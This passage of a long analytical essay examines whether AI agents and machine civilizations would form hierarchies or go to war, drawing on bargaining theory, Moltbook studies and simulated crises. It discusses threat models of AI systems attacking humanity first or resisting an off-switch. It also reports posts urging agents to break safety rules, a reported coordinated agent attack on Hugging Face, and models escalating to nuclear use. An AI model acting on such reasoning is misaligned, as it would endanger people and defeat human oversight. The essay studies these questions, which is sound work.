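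This guarantee assumes that both sides would bargain as before. In the table above, replacing war with a lottery would change how they bargain, because each side would then do better by insisting, whatever the other did. The change is harmless in this example, since the lottery is worth as much to each side as the 60–40 split. But the loser would have to hand over everything, so the proposal still depends on promises that both sides can trust. Clifton notes that the published version requires strong abilities to make commitments and disclose information. It is therefore a better answer to miscoordination than to the other causes of war.

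Surrogate goals apply a similar idea to blackmail. Designers would build an AI to respond to a harmless threat, such as a threat to simulate clouds, as it would to a threat against what its overseers really value. A blackmailer could then get the same concessions with the harmless threat, and nobody would suffer if the blackmailer carried it out.

### War between AI and humanity

Goldstein applies Fearon's theory to AI systems that have goals in conflict with ours, can reason strategically, and are roughly as powerful as humanity. He leaves out much stronger systems because a bargaining model does not apply to them, just as it does not apply to a person who steps on an anthill. The AI systems would not need a state of their own to fight a war, since most wars today are civil wars. If states enslaved AI systems, the systems might rebel as an oppressed ethnic group might.

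Goldstein argues that humans and AI systems would find it hard to agree on who would win a war between them. Nobody has seen a war of this kind, and we can't judge from test scores how well an AI system would fight. Biological weapons might be useless against machines, and machines could decide much faster than human commanders. These points show only that the outcome would be hard to predict, and Goldstein acknowledges that two equally uncertain sides might still agree on the odds. He adds that AI systems might analyse evidence differently from us, that many people might be overconfident because they think of AI as a docile tool, and that both sides would have reason to bluff.

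Under Fearon's strict standard, bluffing about private information is the only rational cause of disagreement. Two agents that draw different conclusions from the same evidence are not both fully rational. This weakens Goldstein's claim that war could break out even if both sides played their best strategies. It matters less for a practical forecast, because we have no reason to expect humans to be fully rational.

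His argument about shifts in power is stronger. AI systems tend to improve as developers use more data and computing power, sometimes gain abilities suddenly, and may increasingly improve one another. If they are the rising power, humanity is in B's position in the example above and has a reason to attack while it still can. The AI systems might foresee this and attack first. Some obvious compromises would also shift the balance of power. Accepting an off-switch would make the AI systems much weaker, and letting them improve themselves a little would leave people weaker in the next dispute.

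Goldstein also asks whether the two sides could keep a war limited. He gives each side a payoff of 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. A side should then hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. Human enemies have sometimes kept wars limited by using what the economist Thomas Schelling called focal points, conspicuous lines that each side expects the other to recognise, such as a shoreline or the difference between soldiers and civilians. Such lines work best when both sides have something similar to lose. AI systems may have no civilians or cities that we could spare in return for their sparing ours, and their data centres may stand inside human cities.

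Based on this diagnosis, he suggests that people could measure AI abilities better, limit how fast those abilities grow, trade with AI systems, or give them political rights. To create focal points, they might give AI systems a territory such as Antarctica. They could also borrow an idea from the physicist Leo Szilard and publish a list that matches each human city with a cluster of computers, so that each side would know what it would lose by attacking.

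Much less of this applies to wars among AI systems. They would have similar things to lose, such as data centres and backups, so they might share focal points that humans and machines could not. They would think at similar speeds, and copies of one program would probably draw similar conclusions from the same evidence. But systems from different developers might be as opaque to one another as they are to us. Sudden shifts in power would probably matter at least as much, because several groups could be improving at once, and any of them might expect to fall behind.

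One of Goldstein's suggestions might make such wars more likely. He proposes that people build AI systems with many different designs, so that the systems find it hard to unite against humanity. But systems that think in very different ways would also find it harder to agree on who would win a fight among themselves. Using many designs might protect people from a united enemy, but people could be living where the systems fight each other.

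### War between distant civilizations

If machine civilizations spread through space, attacks over long distances could take more resources than they are worth. In *Anders Sandberg on war in space* (2023), an interview with 80,000 Hours, the futurist argues that war is likely on some scales and not on others. In Earth orbit, everything is close together, so missiles and debris would be very dangerous, but a target on Mars would have months to move out of a missile's way. Better travel between stars might bring whole solar systems within reach again, so Sandberg does not think that safety simply increases with distance. On the largest scales, he expects peace, because the expansion of the universe carries civilizations apart until they can no longer even exchange signals.

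He is less sure what such civilizations would fight about, but one possibility is values. A civilization that cared only about preventing suffering might want to take resources from a neighbour that caused some suffering, even if the neighbour did more good than harm. This would be a motive for conflict, but it doesn't remove the bargaining range, since the neighbour could agree to cause less suffering in exchange for peace.

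In June 2026 Rob Wiblin presented an analysis by the AI researcher Beren Millidge of a war between two neighbouring galaxies, each filled by one civilization with the best possible technology. The attacker could use the energy of its stars to power lasers with a combined output of 10³⁵ watts, enough to deliver the roughly 10³² joules needed to blow the Earth apart in about a thousandth of a second. But if the galaxies were 2.5 million light years apart, the attacker would see its targets as they were 2.5 million years earlier, and the beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. The attacker could hit a star or a planet, whose path is predictable, but not a habitat that kept changing course at random.

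The attacker could instead launch objects at a large fraction of the speed of light and steer them toward their targets as they approached. If an object traveled at 90% of the speed of light, the light from its launch would reach the defenders more than 250,000 years before it did. The defenders would only need to push it slightly off course, which takes far less energy than launching it. An invasion fleet would also have to slow down, which would make it visible for thousands of years. Millidge concludes that attacking a civilization spread across billions of moving habitats would accomplish little.

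Faster weapons would give less warning. A weapon travelling at 99.9% of the speed of light would hit about 2,500 years after the defenders could see its launch, and they would have to notice the launch among everything else in the sky. That would still leave them a long time to change course, and the attacker would need much more energy for the extra speed.

If defence is this strong, the bargaining problem almost disappears. Suppose each side had only a 10% chance of winning a war it started and the cost of war was still 10. Starting one would be worth nothing to either side, so neither would attack however little it got from a settlement. Wiblin adds that even an AI that wanted only paperclips would make more of them by staying in its own galaxy. The exceptions would be an attacker that valued destruction for its own sake and a defender that had not yet spread out. Humanity is such a defender,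 and is about as vulnerable as a civilization can be because it lives on one planet with a predictable orbit.

Hanson is more worried about borders. In *An Alien War Nightmare* (2022, reprinted in *Our Future*), he considers civilizations that expand at about half the speed of light until they meet, perhaps a billion years from now. He agrees that weapons fired from far away would miss anything that moved unpredictably, so local forces would decide each battle. A civilization that moved more resources to the border than its neighbour did might be able to push the neighbour back. If it advanced at even 2% of the speed of light, it could take all its neighbour's territory before the expansion of the universe separated them. Fear of this might lead civilizations to tax their interiors heavily for aeons to prepare for war with neighbours they had never met.

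This would require several conditions. Civilizations must plan for the very long term, and they must be able to move military resources quickly and cheaply, but not turn them back to peaceful uses. The defender's advantage must be fairly small. Governments must be strong enough to tax distant regions, but too weak to stop their own side from fleeing or surrendering when outnumbered. Hanson presents this as a nightmare rather than a forecast, and each condition is open to doubt.

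Millidge's analysis mainly challenges the condition about defence, but not conclusively, because much of the defender's advantage in his example comes from the 2.5 million light years between the two sides. An army already waiting at a border would not have to cross that distance. Still, civilizations could learn from physics how strong defence is long before they met anyone. If it turned out to be very strong, they would have less reason to fear neighbours whose intentions they couldn't know.

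In Hanson's nightmare, two equally prepared civilizations might spend most of what they owned on weapons, then meet, see that neither could win, and stay at peace. Fearon's basic calculation leaves out this waste because it counts only the losses from war itself. If three civilizations met, two could instead ally against the third and divide its territory. Hanson thinks this would give each civilization a reason to appear similar to its neighbours, so that they would choose it as an ally.

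## What groups of AI agents do today

Researchers can already observe how AI agents deal with one another. An agent here is a program, usually built on a language model, that acts toward a goal instead of only answering questions. No group of agents yet runs a territory or has to support itself. Even in small experiments, it is hard to tell how much of the agents' behaviour comes from their situation and how much from how people built, prompted and trained them.

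### Moltbook

Moltbook, launched on 28 January 2026, is a discussion site like Reddit, but only AI agents are supposed to post, comment and vote. People take part through agents they own. In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) analysed nine days of Moltbook's public records, covering 27,269 agents, 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments. They write that the agents developed governance, economies and organised religion within three to five days.

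This claim rests on keyword counts. The researchers searched every post and comment for words in ten social categories and found 99,952 mentions of governance, 99,379 of economy and 74,138 of conflict. They list "war and argument" together as the human parallel to conflict, so a quarrel about software could count. The counts don't show whether any agent made a rule that others followed. Keyword searches can also mislead. A separate search for cryptocurrency terms matched over half of all posts, partly because one of the terms, "MOLT", is in the platform's name. Only 35 posts explicitly discussed the digital token called MOLT.

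The agents hardly conversed, which is why the study's subtitle refers to an "illusion of sociality." Almost 89% of comments replied directly to a post instead of to another comment, and no exchange went more than four replies deep. Only 4.1% of the links between agents went both ways. About half of all comments were exact copies of others, and one text appeared 10,637 times. Nearly half of the communities that agents created went silent within an hour. The best-known religion, the lobster-themed Crustafarianism, had 51 subscribers.

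It is also unclear how much of this was the agents' own doing. Activity peaked during North American and European business hours, which suggests that people were running many of the agents interactively. About one agent in seven shared a naming pattern, a schedule or duplicate content with other agents, which suggests a common owner. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) cites research finding that Moltbook agents' behaviour depends mainly on a configuration file that their owners can edit, and very little on how other agents respond to them.

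The closest thing to enforcement in Zhang and colleagues' data is how agents responded to manipulative posts, such as those urging them to break their safety rules. About 7.5% of responses were warnings or reports, while 17% treated the post as interesting philosophy. A warning is some evidence that an agent can recognise a breach, which was one of Hodgson's conditions for a rule. But governance also requires that breaches have consequences, and the study doesn't show that they did.

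### Unequal attention

Several studies report that a few Moltbook agents received most of the attention. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) examined 15,083 active accounts over the first twelve days. Upvotes were much more concentrated than posts, with a Gini coefficient of 0.992 compared with 0.601, where the maximum is 1. The top 1% of accounts received 97% of the upvotes. The first quarter of accounts to post averaged 1,692 upvotes each and the last quarter averaged 1.9, although the medians were much closer, at 21 and 1.

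The early accounts may have attracted more votes because they were already popular, but they also had more days to collect votes, and perhaps help from the platform or more skilled owners. Price and colleagues therefore don't claim to have found the cause. The vote counts are also doubtful. One post received 886,840 upvotes, about 59 times the number of accounts in the study. Agents that never posted could have voted, and the press reported over 1.5 million sign-ups. But Zhang and colleagues describe a post containing working code for exploiting a flaw in the voting system, so some of the inequality in votes may come from cheating.

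Measures that don't use votes also show a good deal of inequality. In *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026), the top 10% of agents received nearly half of all incoming interactions. *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (2026) reports a Gini coefficient of 0.84 for how much agents wrote, compared with 0.47 on Reddit. The busiest agent wrote 4,219 posts and comments in two weeks. But writing a lot doesn't necessarily give an agent influence, so the inequality in writing is weak evidence of hierarchy.

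Inequality counts as stratification only if it lasts. *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) scored agents by how well connected their contacts were, found that a small core had most of the influence, and called this a hierarchical structure. But *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) built a separate network for each day and found no persistent core. Influence was concentrated at first and then spread out as the platform grew. These findings could both be right, because a few agents can have most of the influence at any one time without the same agents keeping it. At most, some agents on Moltbook seem to have had short-lived prestige.

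Controlled experiments give a better idea of how such inequality arises. Chupilkin (2026), in *Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations*, asked 1,000 fresh copies of the model GPT-5.6 Sol which of 114 economics papers they would read, based on titles and abstracts. The copies chose one after another in ten communities of 100. Copies in five of the communities could see how often earlier copies had picked each paper, and the rest couldn't. Seeing the counts raised the average Gini coefficient for the papers from 0.753 to 0.844. In a second experiment with 200 agents, Chupilkin gave randomly chosen papers five selections at the start. Later agents picked those papers 60% of the time, compared with about 14% for the others.

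So a lucky start can become a large advantage even when no agent wants status. But most of the inequality appeared even without social information, because copies of one model tend to like the same papers. The experiment also ranked papers, which can't give orders or use their popularity to gain more. If agents chose whom to consult in the same way, some could become prominent by luck, but they would still need a way to turn that prominence into power over the rest.

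*Emergence, Asymmetry, and Value in AI Networks* (2026) describes something closer to a ranking among the agents themselves. In sessions of about an hour with 9 to 25 agents, some agents were imitated more than others, which the study calls a "proto-hierarchy". Its designers had added follower counts and a public ranking, which could have caused this pattern, but they report that it first appeared before any ranking existed. The sessions were too short to show whether the same agents would remain the most imitated.

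### Simulated societies

Moltbook agents lose nothing by ignoring one another. In a simulated society, researchers can make agents depend on each other for food or work, but the researchers then have to decide what the agents need and what they can do to get it.

In *Artificial Leviathan*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested whether language-model agents would behave as the philosopher Thomas Hobbes predicted people would. Hobbes argued that people without a ruler would fear one another so much that they would agree to obey a ruler. Nine agents each began with two units of food and ten of land, and every day they could farm, trade or rob. At first they robbed each other. Over time they submitted to stronger agents in return for protection, until one agent had authority over all the others and they traded peacefully.

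The designers supplied nearly everything needed to produce this story. They gave each agent random scores for aggressiveness, covetousness and strength. The prompts told agents to care about survival and pleasure, to want peace and stability for the sake of long-term survival, and to hope for social status as a path to reproduction. Agents could choose to concede to one another, and the designers expected the resulting hierarchies to meet the agents' need for safety. Dai and colleagues found that the outcome varied with factors such as the agents' memory and the available resources. Because Hobbes is a famous author, the model's training data also probably included his argument. The result therefore shows that language models can act out that argument when given the motives he assumed, but it gives little reason to expect the same from machines without those motives.

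In a more recent study, *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to design a simulation without built-in rulers. They placed 18 copies of the model DeepSeek-V3 in a simulated village for 30 rounds and ran each version five times. Two families had six members each, and the other six agents had no relatives. In each round the agents formed communities, proposed who should do which work, chose their own work and shared what they produced. No agent had to accept a proposal. The researchers measured an agent's authority by how far others adopted its proposals.

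Authority stayed unequal throughout the simulation. The best predictor was how actively an agent made proposals, while neither its wealth nor how much it communicated had a reliable effect. This is influence over the agenda, which could matter a great deal in a real organisation. But the simulation had no penalties, so this authority was closer to prestige than to command.

Besides families, the researchers had built in software modules that made each agent assess the others' emotions, judge them morally and track how close it felt to them. Without these modules, DeepSeek's average authority score fell from 0.186 to 0.056, and proposals between the two families fell from 6.9% to 0.7% of the total. Yet the measure of specialisation stayed at about 0.97. The agents could still divide up the work after most of the authority had gone, as one would expect if specialisation and rank have different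 causes.

Ji and colleagues argue that the modules, rather than the model's training, produced the social order, though they acknowledge that they can't fully rule out the influence of training data. If they're right, the order depended on humanlike social feelings that designers could leave out of other machines. The evidence from other models is less solid than it looks. The published results for GPT-4o-mini match DeepSeek's to three decimal places on several measures, which is so unlikely for two different models that it may be a reporting error. Authority also fell in a third model, Gemini-2.5-flash-lite, but only from 0.382 to 0.234.

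### Simulated crises

Research on conflict has mostly put language models in charge of simulated states. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had eight copies of a model each run an invented country, and repeated this with several models, all now obsolete. Most models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably. Some built up arms against one another, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. In another 2024 study, Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. They also found that changes to the scenario strongly affected the models.

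Newer models also escalate when researchers place them in a simulated nuclear crisis. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games with 329 turns in all. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear attack. No model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, although models sometimes reduced the level of violence. Threats provoked escalation more often than compliance. All-out nuclear attacks happened, but rarely.

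Three of the games matched a model against a copy of itself, and the copies did not accommodate each other either. This is some evidence that copies will not always get along, at least when they are assigned to lead opposing countries. It is weaker evidence about copies that share a goal.

The design of the games made peace difficult. The scenarios included fear of a first strike and threats to a regime's survival. Both sides moved at once, and random accidents sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, without the opponent knowing it was an accident. Every game ended with a winner. These are close to the conditions under which, according to bargaining theory, rational parties would fight, so we can't learn from the games whether machines would create such conditions for themselves. The results also depended heavily on deadlines. Against other models, GPT-5.2 won none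 of its open-ended games and 75% of those with a deadline, while Claude won all of its open-ended games and a third of those with a deadline.

Other research finds more restraint. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models for advice in 151 scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model. Nearly all of these recommendations were for threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended use most often, in 1.9% of answers, but it also recommended no escalation in 58%, more than any other model.

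These models answered one question at a time, with no opponent to respond. That may be part of why they seem less aggressive than Payne's, since a cautious first move can still lead to war if each side reacts strongly to the other. It also makes the benchmark better evidence about advisers than about groups of agents. Even the advice was inconsistent. When the researchers asked the same question about escalation five times, with the options in random order, a model gave the same answer all five times in only 43% of cases.

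Payne describes an earlier tournament without armies, which he ran with Baptiste Alloui-Cros. It was based on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Over nearly 32,000 decisions, OpenAI's models kept cooperating even in hostile groups, where this badly hurt their results, while Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents. A tendency shared by all language models to fight or to cooperate would not explain this difference.

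In August 2026, METR reported that hundreds of OpenAI's agents had worked together to attack the AI company Hugging Face the month before. This was an intrusion rather than a war under the definition of organised war used here, because OpenAI had the authority and the means to stop the agents. But it suggests that AI agents can coordinate on a large scale more easily than the small simulations might imply.

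### Whether the agents are imitating us

Language models learned from human writing, which is full of kings, councils, feuds and wars. So in almost all of the evidence above, models that form something like a government or start a war may be continuing a familiar story instead of responding to their situation.

In an experiment published in 2025, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had language-model agents meet in pairs and choose names for something, and rewarded them if their choices matched. The whole population came to use one name, although no agent could see the population as a whole. Barrie and Törnberg objected that such results look the same as data leakage, meaning that the models may have been trained on accounts of similar experiments. In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), the experimenters agreed that contamination is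 an important problem but denied that it explained their findings. The results gave them some support, since groups developed preferences for certain names even when individual agents had none. This defense may not extend to a ruling class, which is far more complex than a shared name and appears much more often in training data.

Some results from the crisis studies suggest that human writing does matter. Jensen and colleagues put different countries into otherwise identical scenarios, and seven of the eight models recommended nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. This could reflect what people write about North Korea, although Jensen and colleagues point out that different advice for different states may be strategically sound. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) examines whether cultural associations in the training text of a particular language can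 strengthen restraint. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English. The strategic facts are the same in both languages, so the difference probably comes from something the models learned along with the language.

Agents that were never trained on text can also form ranks. Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained 300 populations of six agents from scratch by reinforcement learning, in which programs adjust their behaviour to earn a higher score. The agents met in random pairs, and each chose to be aggressive or to give way. An aggressive agent gained 5 points if its opponent gave way, and the opponent lost 2. If both gave way, neither gained anything, and if both were aggressive, each lost 10. Each agent could see only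 which opponent it was facing.

The populations settled into stable hierarchies, in which one agent in each pair was usually aggressive and the other usually gave way. The 300 populations produced 248 different hierarchies, and only 17 of these contained a loop, such as A dominating B, B dominating C and C dominating A. Six agents can be ranked from top to bottom in 720 ways, and choosing a ranking at random for each population would produce close to 248 different ones, so rank seems to have depended on accidents of early play. By gradually hiding opponents' identities, the researchers showed that the hierarchies depended on agents recognising one another. Trained agents could pass on their hierarchy to new populations, which makes it look a little like a custom.

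This is good evidence that dominance doesn't require human stories or a built-in desire for status. But the scoring made it useful for one agent in each pair to give way. Taking turns being aggressive would have been fairer, with each agent averaging 1.5 points per game, but agents that saw only their opponent's identity couldn't tell whose turn it was. The experiment shows how ranks can form when agents have no better way to settle conflicts, though real machines would often have one.

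### Whether imitation would count as persistence

Hierarchy and war could persist among AI agents even if imitation explained every case of them. Human institutions also last because newcomers copy them, as Liberia's settlers may have done. But machines would have to copy the practice, not only the talk. A constitution written by an agent becomes an institution when other agents obey it and punish those who don't, and the punished agents are no better off if the idea came from a book.

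The cause of ranks among agents still matters for predicting whether they will last. If agents copy ranks from humans, the ranks should weaken when developers change the training data or the prompts, and they might fade as machines learn more from one another and less from us. If ranks come from the situation, they should reappear after someone abolishes them, regardless of the training data.

An experiment could vary the two causes separately. Researchers could give groups of 100 agents a shared job, such as moving goods between simulated warehouses. Half of the groups would consist of language models, and half would consist of agents trained from scratch on that job alone. In some groups of each kind, command would be useful because each agent could read only ten messages a round and frequent emergencies would leave no time for agreement. The other groups would have plenty of time and full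 information. All agents would start with equal powers, and the instructions would not mention leaders, votes or status.

The researchers would then measure how often agents followed an instruction that their own information indicated they should reject, whether others penalised them for refusing, and whether the same agents kept giving instructions after the job changed. The two explanations predict different results.

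| Explanation | Little need for command | Strong need for command |
|---|---|---|
| The situation produces command | Neither kind of group forms it | Both kinds form it |
| Imitation produces command | Only language models form it | Only language models form it |

A mixture is more likely. Suppose agents trained from scratch followed unwelcome instructions 10% of the time under easy conditions and 40% under hard ones, while language models did so 30% and 60% of the time. Hard conditions would then add 30 percentage points in both kinds of group, and the 20-point gap between them could be due to what the language models had read. If hard conditions made a difference only among language models, they would seem to be triggering something the models had learned.

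Researchers could also test whether ranks return by wiping the agents' memories, shuffling their names and giving a few randomly chosen agents a head start, as Chupilkin did with papers. If a chain of command formed again with different agents at the top, the cause would probably be the job, not the agents who had held the posts.

Agents trained from scratch are much less capable than language models, so a difference between the two could reflect ability rather than what the language models had read. A fairer comparison would use language models trained on text without rulers or wars, but so much human writing mentions them that little would be left to train on. Running the same job in several languages, as the nuclear study did with English and Japanese, would take much less computing. If the groups' ranks changed with the language while the warehouses stayed the same, at least part of the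 hierarchy would have come from what the models had read.

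## How a single power, competition or lock-in would settle the outcome

Experiments might show why ranks form among AI agents, but ranks that form quickly may not last. Suppose a ministry run entirely by machines still has a chain of command 500 years from now. The chain of command might have lasted by choice, because someone with the power to abolish it wanted to keep it. It might have lasted by selection, because ministries without one lost their territory to ministries that had one. Or it might have lasted by lock-in, because the founders built the machines so that nobody could change the arrangement, even after it had stopped being useful. An army could last in the same ways.

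The explanations matter because they imply different ways for a feature such as a chain of command to end. If someone has chosen it, it lasts until whoever is in control prefers something else. If competition favours it, it should return after a reform as long as rivals remain, but it could disappear once they are gone. If it is locked in, it would outlast both the rivals and any wish to keep it. The causes can also combine. For example, competition might leave one winner, whose rulers choose a set of laws and then lock them in.

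### Bostrom's two scenarios

Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) describes how competition could eliminate nearly everything we value while producing ever more complex and capable forms of organisation. In a scenario he calls the Mindless Outsourcers, emulations buy abilities instead of keeping their own. They hire modules for arithmetic and language, and eventually executive modules that run their lives for them. Emulations that insist on doing their own thinking are less efficient, and over time they lose out to those that outsource more. The result could be a rich and intricate economy in which nobody is conscious.

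In his other scenario, All-Work-And-No-Fun, the winners are conscious but do nothing except dull, repetitive work. Anyone who spends time on music, friendship or play falls behind those who don't.

He thinks these outcomes are less far-fetched than they sound because our comfort depends on unusual conditions. Most people in rich countries have fewer children than they could support, so economies have grown faster than populations. Among emulations, rapid copying could reverse this and push incomes down to about subsistence, as in Hanson's and Shulman's accounts, leaving nothing for hobbies. Spreading through space in all directions at the speed of light would not prevent this fall in incomes, because resources would grow only at a rate proportional to the square of time, and exponential population growth would soon overtake that.

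People and animals already do many things that seem useless, which is one reason for hope. Biologists explain some of these as signals that are hard to fake. A peacock with a huge tail, for instance, shows that it is fit enough to carry one. Future minds might make music for similar reasons. Bostrom doubts that we can rely on this. Many such displays exist to attract mates, which machines may not need, and an auditor who could inspect a mind directly would make most displays unnecessary.

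The reasoning in both scenarios also applies to ranks and armies, though neither scenario is about them. Under strong enough competition, an institution lasts only if it helps those who have it win. Chains of command would spread if they led to faster decisions, whether or not anyone liked them, and would die out if they wasted too much information. The theory of competition doesn't settle which would happen.

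### Why he thinks only a singleton could prevent this

Bostrom argues that banning ruthless competitors would not be enough, because new ones could emerge as minds learn and combine in unexpected ways. He would instead change what it takes to succeed, for example by taxing outsourcing and subsidising minds that are conscious and enjoy life. But one country could not do this alone for long. Suppose two powers start equally rich, and one spends enough on its citizens' enjoyment to grow by 9% a year instead of 10%. If growth continued for 500 years, the slower power would end up with about 1% of their combined wealth. Among emulations this could happen much sooner, and a power that foresaw its decline might abandon the policy in advance.

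A singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level, would have no rival that could outcompete it. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control evolution in the long term. He argues that we have no strong reason to rule out the bleak scenarios, though he does not claim they are the default.

Bostrom also considers whether a war could end well for minds that care about more than growth. The two sides would probably not be divided strictly by whether they valued enjoyment. If advanced minds could bind themselves permanently to an alliance, some that valued enjoyment might negotiate a place in the winning coalition and be safe forever. But an alliance that nobody could leave or challenge would itself be a singleton, and Bostrom would rather create one without the war.

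The weakest step in the argument is from a falling share to a disaster. In the example, the slower power has 1% of the wealth but is vastly richer than when it started. Bostrom himself distinguishes between agents who run out of resources and die, and agents who survive but control an ever smaller fraction of the world. He thinks the second outcome would still be a terrible waste, because others would have used up resources that could have supported worthwhile lives, but that is a judgement about value. Whether the slower power would survive depends mainly on whether it could defend itself. If defence is as strong between galaxies as Beren Millidge's analysis of war in space suggests, it might not need a singleton to protect it.

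### Whether competition would preserve what people value

Beren Millidge's *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026) argues that competition has a better record than Bostrom's scenarios suggest. Plankton live in a fairly uniform ocean and compete fiercely for light, yet no species has replaced all the others. When one species becomes common, others gain by evolving ways to counter it, which reduces its advantage. Weaker powers can similarly reduce a strong one's advantage by uniting against it.

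He thinks human values also came out of competition. Groups whose members cooperate tend to beat individuals who don't. Affection makes cooperation easier, and anger leads people to punish cheats. A repeated prisoner's dilemma shows how cooperation can pay off. Suppose each agent gets 3 points per round if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat, while an agent that cheats a cooperator gets 5. If cheating once ends cooperation for good, and *δ* is the chance that the game continues after each round, cooperating is worth 3/(1 − *δ*) and cheating is worth 5 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*). Cooperating is at least as good as cheating whenever *δ* is 0.5 or more.

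This result holds only if the victim can retaliate. An agent strong enough to take its 5 points every round has no selfish reason to cooperate, however long the game lasts. Millidge therefore expects competition to produce recognisable values only under certain conditions, and he asks whether machines would meet them.

| Condition | Why it supports human-like values | What machines might change |
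|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | The rest can unite against a bully | One system could become stronger than all the others together |
| Gains from trade | Fighting costs both sides something | Systems with one narrow goal each may have little to trade |
| Some risk of cheating | Honesty and fairness help to control it | Machines that can read each other's thoughts may not need such values |
| Memory and reputation | Cheats lose future partners | Better memories could make cooperation easier |
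| Limited computing power | Agents rely on general rules, such as not stealing | A system might calculate exactly when theft pays |

Machines might also merge instead of trading, which would make it unclear who was cooperating with whom. He thinks a world of very capable machines could be even more cooperative than ours yet have little that a moral philosopher would recognise as values.

Several readers of the talk's version on the forum LessWrong thought Millidge was still too optimistic. One argued that evolution could have solved the same problems with social instincts as different from ours as a crab's leg is from a mouse's. Another pointed out that machines could develop trust and reputation among themselves without extending either to people. Corporations already make agreements and protect their reputations, but a world of only corporations would be dead. A third distinguished agents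 that value cooperation for itself from agents that cooperate because it benefits them. The second kind would betray their allies once circumstances changed, so their alliances wouldn't be friendships. In a reply that appears to be his own, Millidge agrees that competition doesn't always produce goodness, and says only that it can and that it did in human evolution.

I think the objection about friendship is right about value, but it matters less for rank and war. Two groups of machines that cooperate only because they benefit from it are still at peace. That peace would be fairly secure if the benefits were large and lasting, but fragile if they could disappear suddenly.

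In a 2025 talk titled *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates two problems with competition that people often confuse. The first is that competition can leave everyone worse off, as when two countries build huge arsenals though both would have preferred small ones. Everyone then has a reason to coordinate, and better technology may help them do it. The second, harder problem arises when good values are themselves a disadvantage. Carlsmith doubts the common "strategy-stealing assumption" that an agent with good values can copy whatever strategy its rivals use and put what it wins to better use.

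His main example is agents he calls locusts, which want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. A locust might burn most of a galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner. At half the speed of light, a journey of a billion light years takes two billion years, so a 1% increase in speed would save about 20 million years. An agent that wanted to use the galaxy could not copy this strategy without destroying what it wanted to use. It could not negotiate with the locusts either, because they like burning galaxies. The assumption could also fail if good agents refuse to lie or exploit others, spend longer thinking about what is right, or have fragile humans to protect.

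Two powers that see weapons as a regrettable expense can bargain over how many to build, but they may have nothing to offer a power that wants weapons for their own sake. Carlsmith allows that a world of locusts might be less empty than it sounds, since locusts would need spaceships and great intelligence, and perhaps any mind that can reflect on itself is conscious. But he notes that they would still have war, and he thinks the best futures would require a good deal of control over competition, even though such control risks tyranny or stagnation.

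One reply to Carlsmith puts the chance that defenders have the advantage in space at perhaps 80%, and infers that leaving locusts entirely alone would lose only about 20% of the future's value. The estimate is a guess, and it covers only what locusts could take by force. They could still win a race for unclaimed galaxies, a danger the reply mentions separately.

### Whether a singleton would form and last

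Millidge doubts that one AI system would quickly outgrow all the others, because extra intelligence seems to bring diminishing returns. But he thinks a singleton could form more slowly. Conquered land pays for more troops, but the first successful empire didn't take over the world because its ruler had to rely on other people. A pharaoh had to send a general who might prefer to be pharaoh himself, and officials who might keep the taxes. An AI ruler could send a copy of itself, like the rulers in Hanson's emulation society, and stay in constant contact with it. If this removed most of the difficulty of coordination, minds might combine into far larger ones, much as single cells combined into animals.

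He suggests that the world could drift toward a singleton because there is no way out of one. If a singleton has a 0.1% chance of forming each year, the chance that it forms within 1,000 years is about 63%, and within 10,000 years it is almost certain. But this depends on the singleton being permanent. If it also had a 0.1% chance of breaking up each year, the world would have a singleton only half the time in the long run.

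Distance is one reason a single power might break up. A single mind spread around a star would need minutes for each thought because signals cannot travel faster than light. A message to Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system to the Sun, takes over four years each way, so a colony there would have to make most of its own decisions. Bostrom proposes giving all colonists a basic desire to obey the singleton's laws and to pass that desire on. He also proposes waiting to expand until engineers can do this reliably. Millidge agrees that the size of such an order would depend on how well it could align its successors. He also describes "mind cancer", in which a part of the larger mind begins to reproduce for its own benefit.

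A singleton, a single supreme authority over the world, might also be temporary by design. In some slime moulds, cells that live separately come together to reproduce and then disperse. Minds might likewise unite to deal with an emergency and separate afterwards.

### How much hierarchy peace requires

A singleton rules out war between independent powers by definition. If two regions of a world state fought for a year and the centre could not stop them, the singleton would have ended. The useful questions are how long a singleton could last and how much hierarchy it would need to keep the peace.

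To deter attacks, a peaceful order must be able to defeat any attacker, and potential attackers must know it. Bostrom's singleton can take forms that need very different amounts of hierarchy.

| Form of singleton | What stops an attack | Hierarchy it needs |
|---|---|---|
| World dictatorship | The ruler's forces | A permanent ruler and a chain of command |
| Democratic world government | Police under elected officials | A chain of command, with leaders whom voters can replace |
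| Permanent alliance of leading powers | The members' combined forces | Members may be equals, but outsiders may not be |
| Self-enforcing moral code | Everyone who turns on the attacker | Possibly very little |

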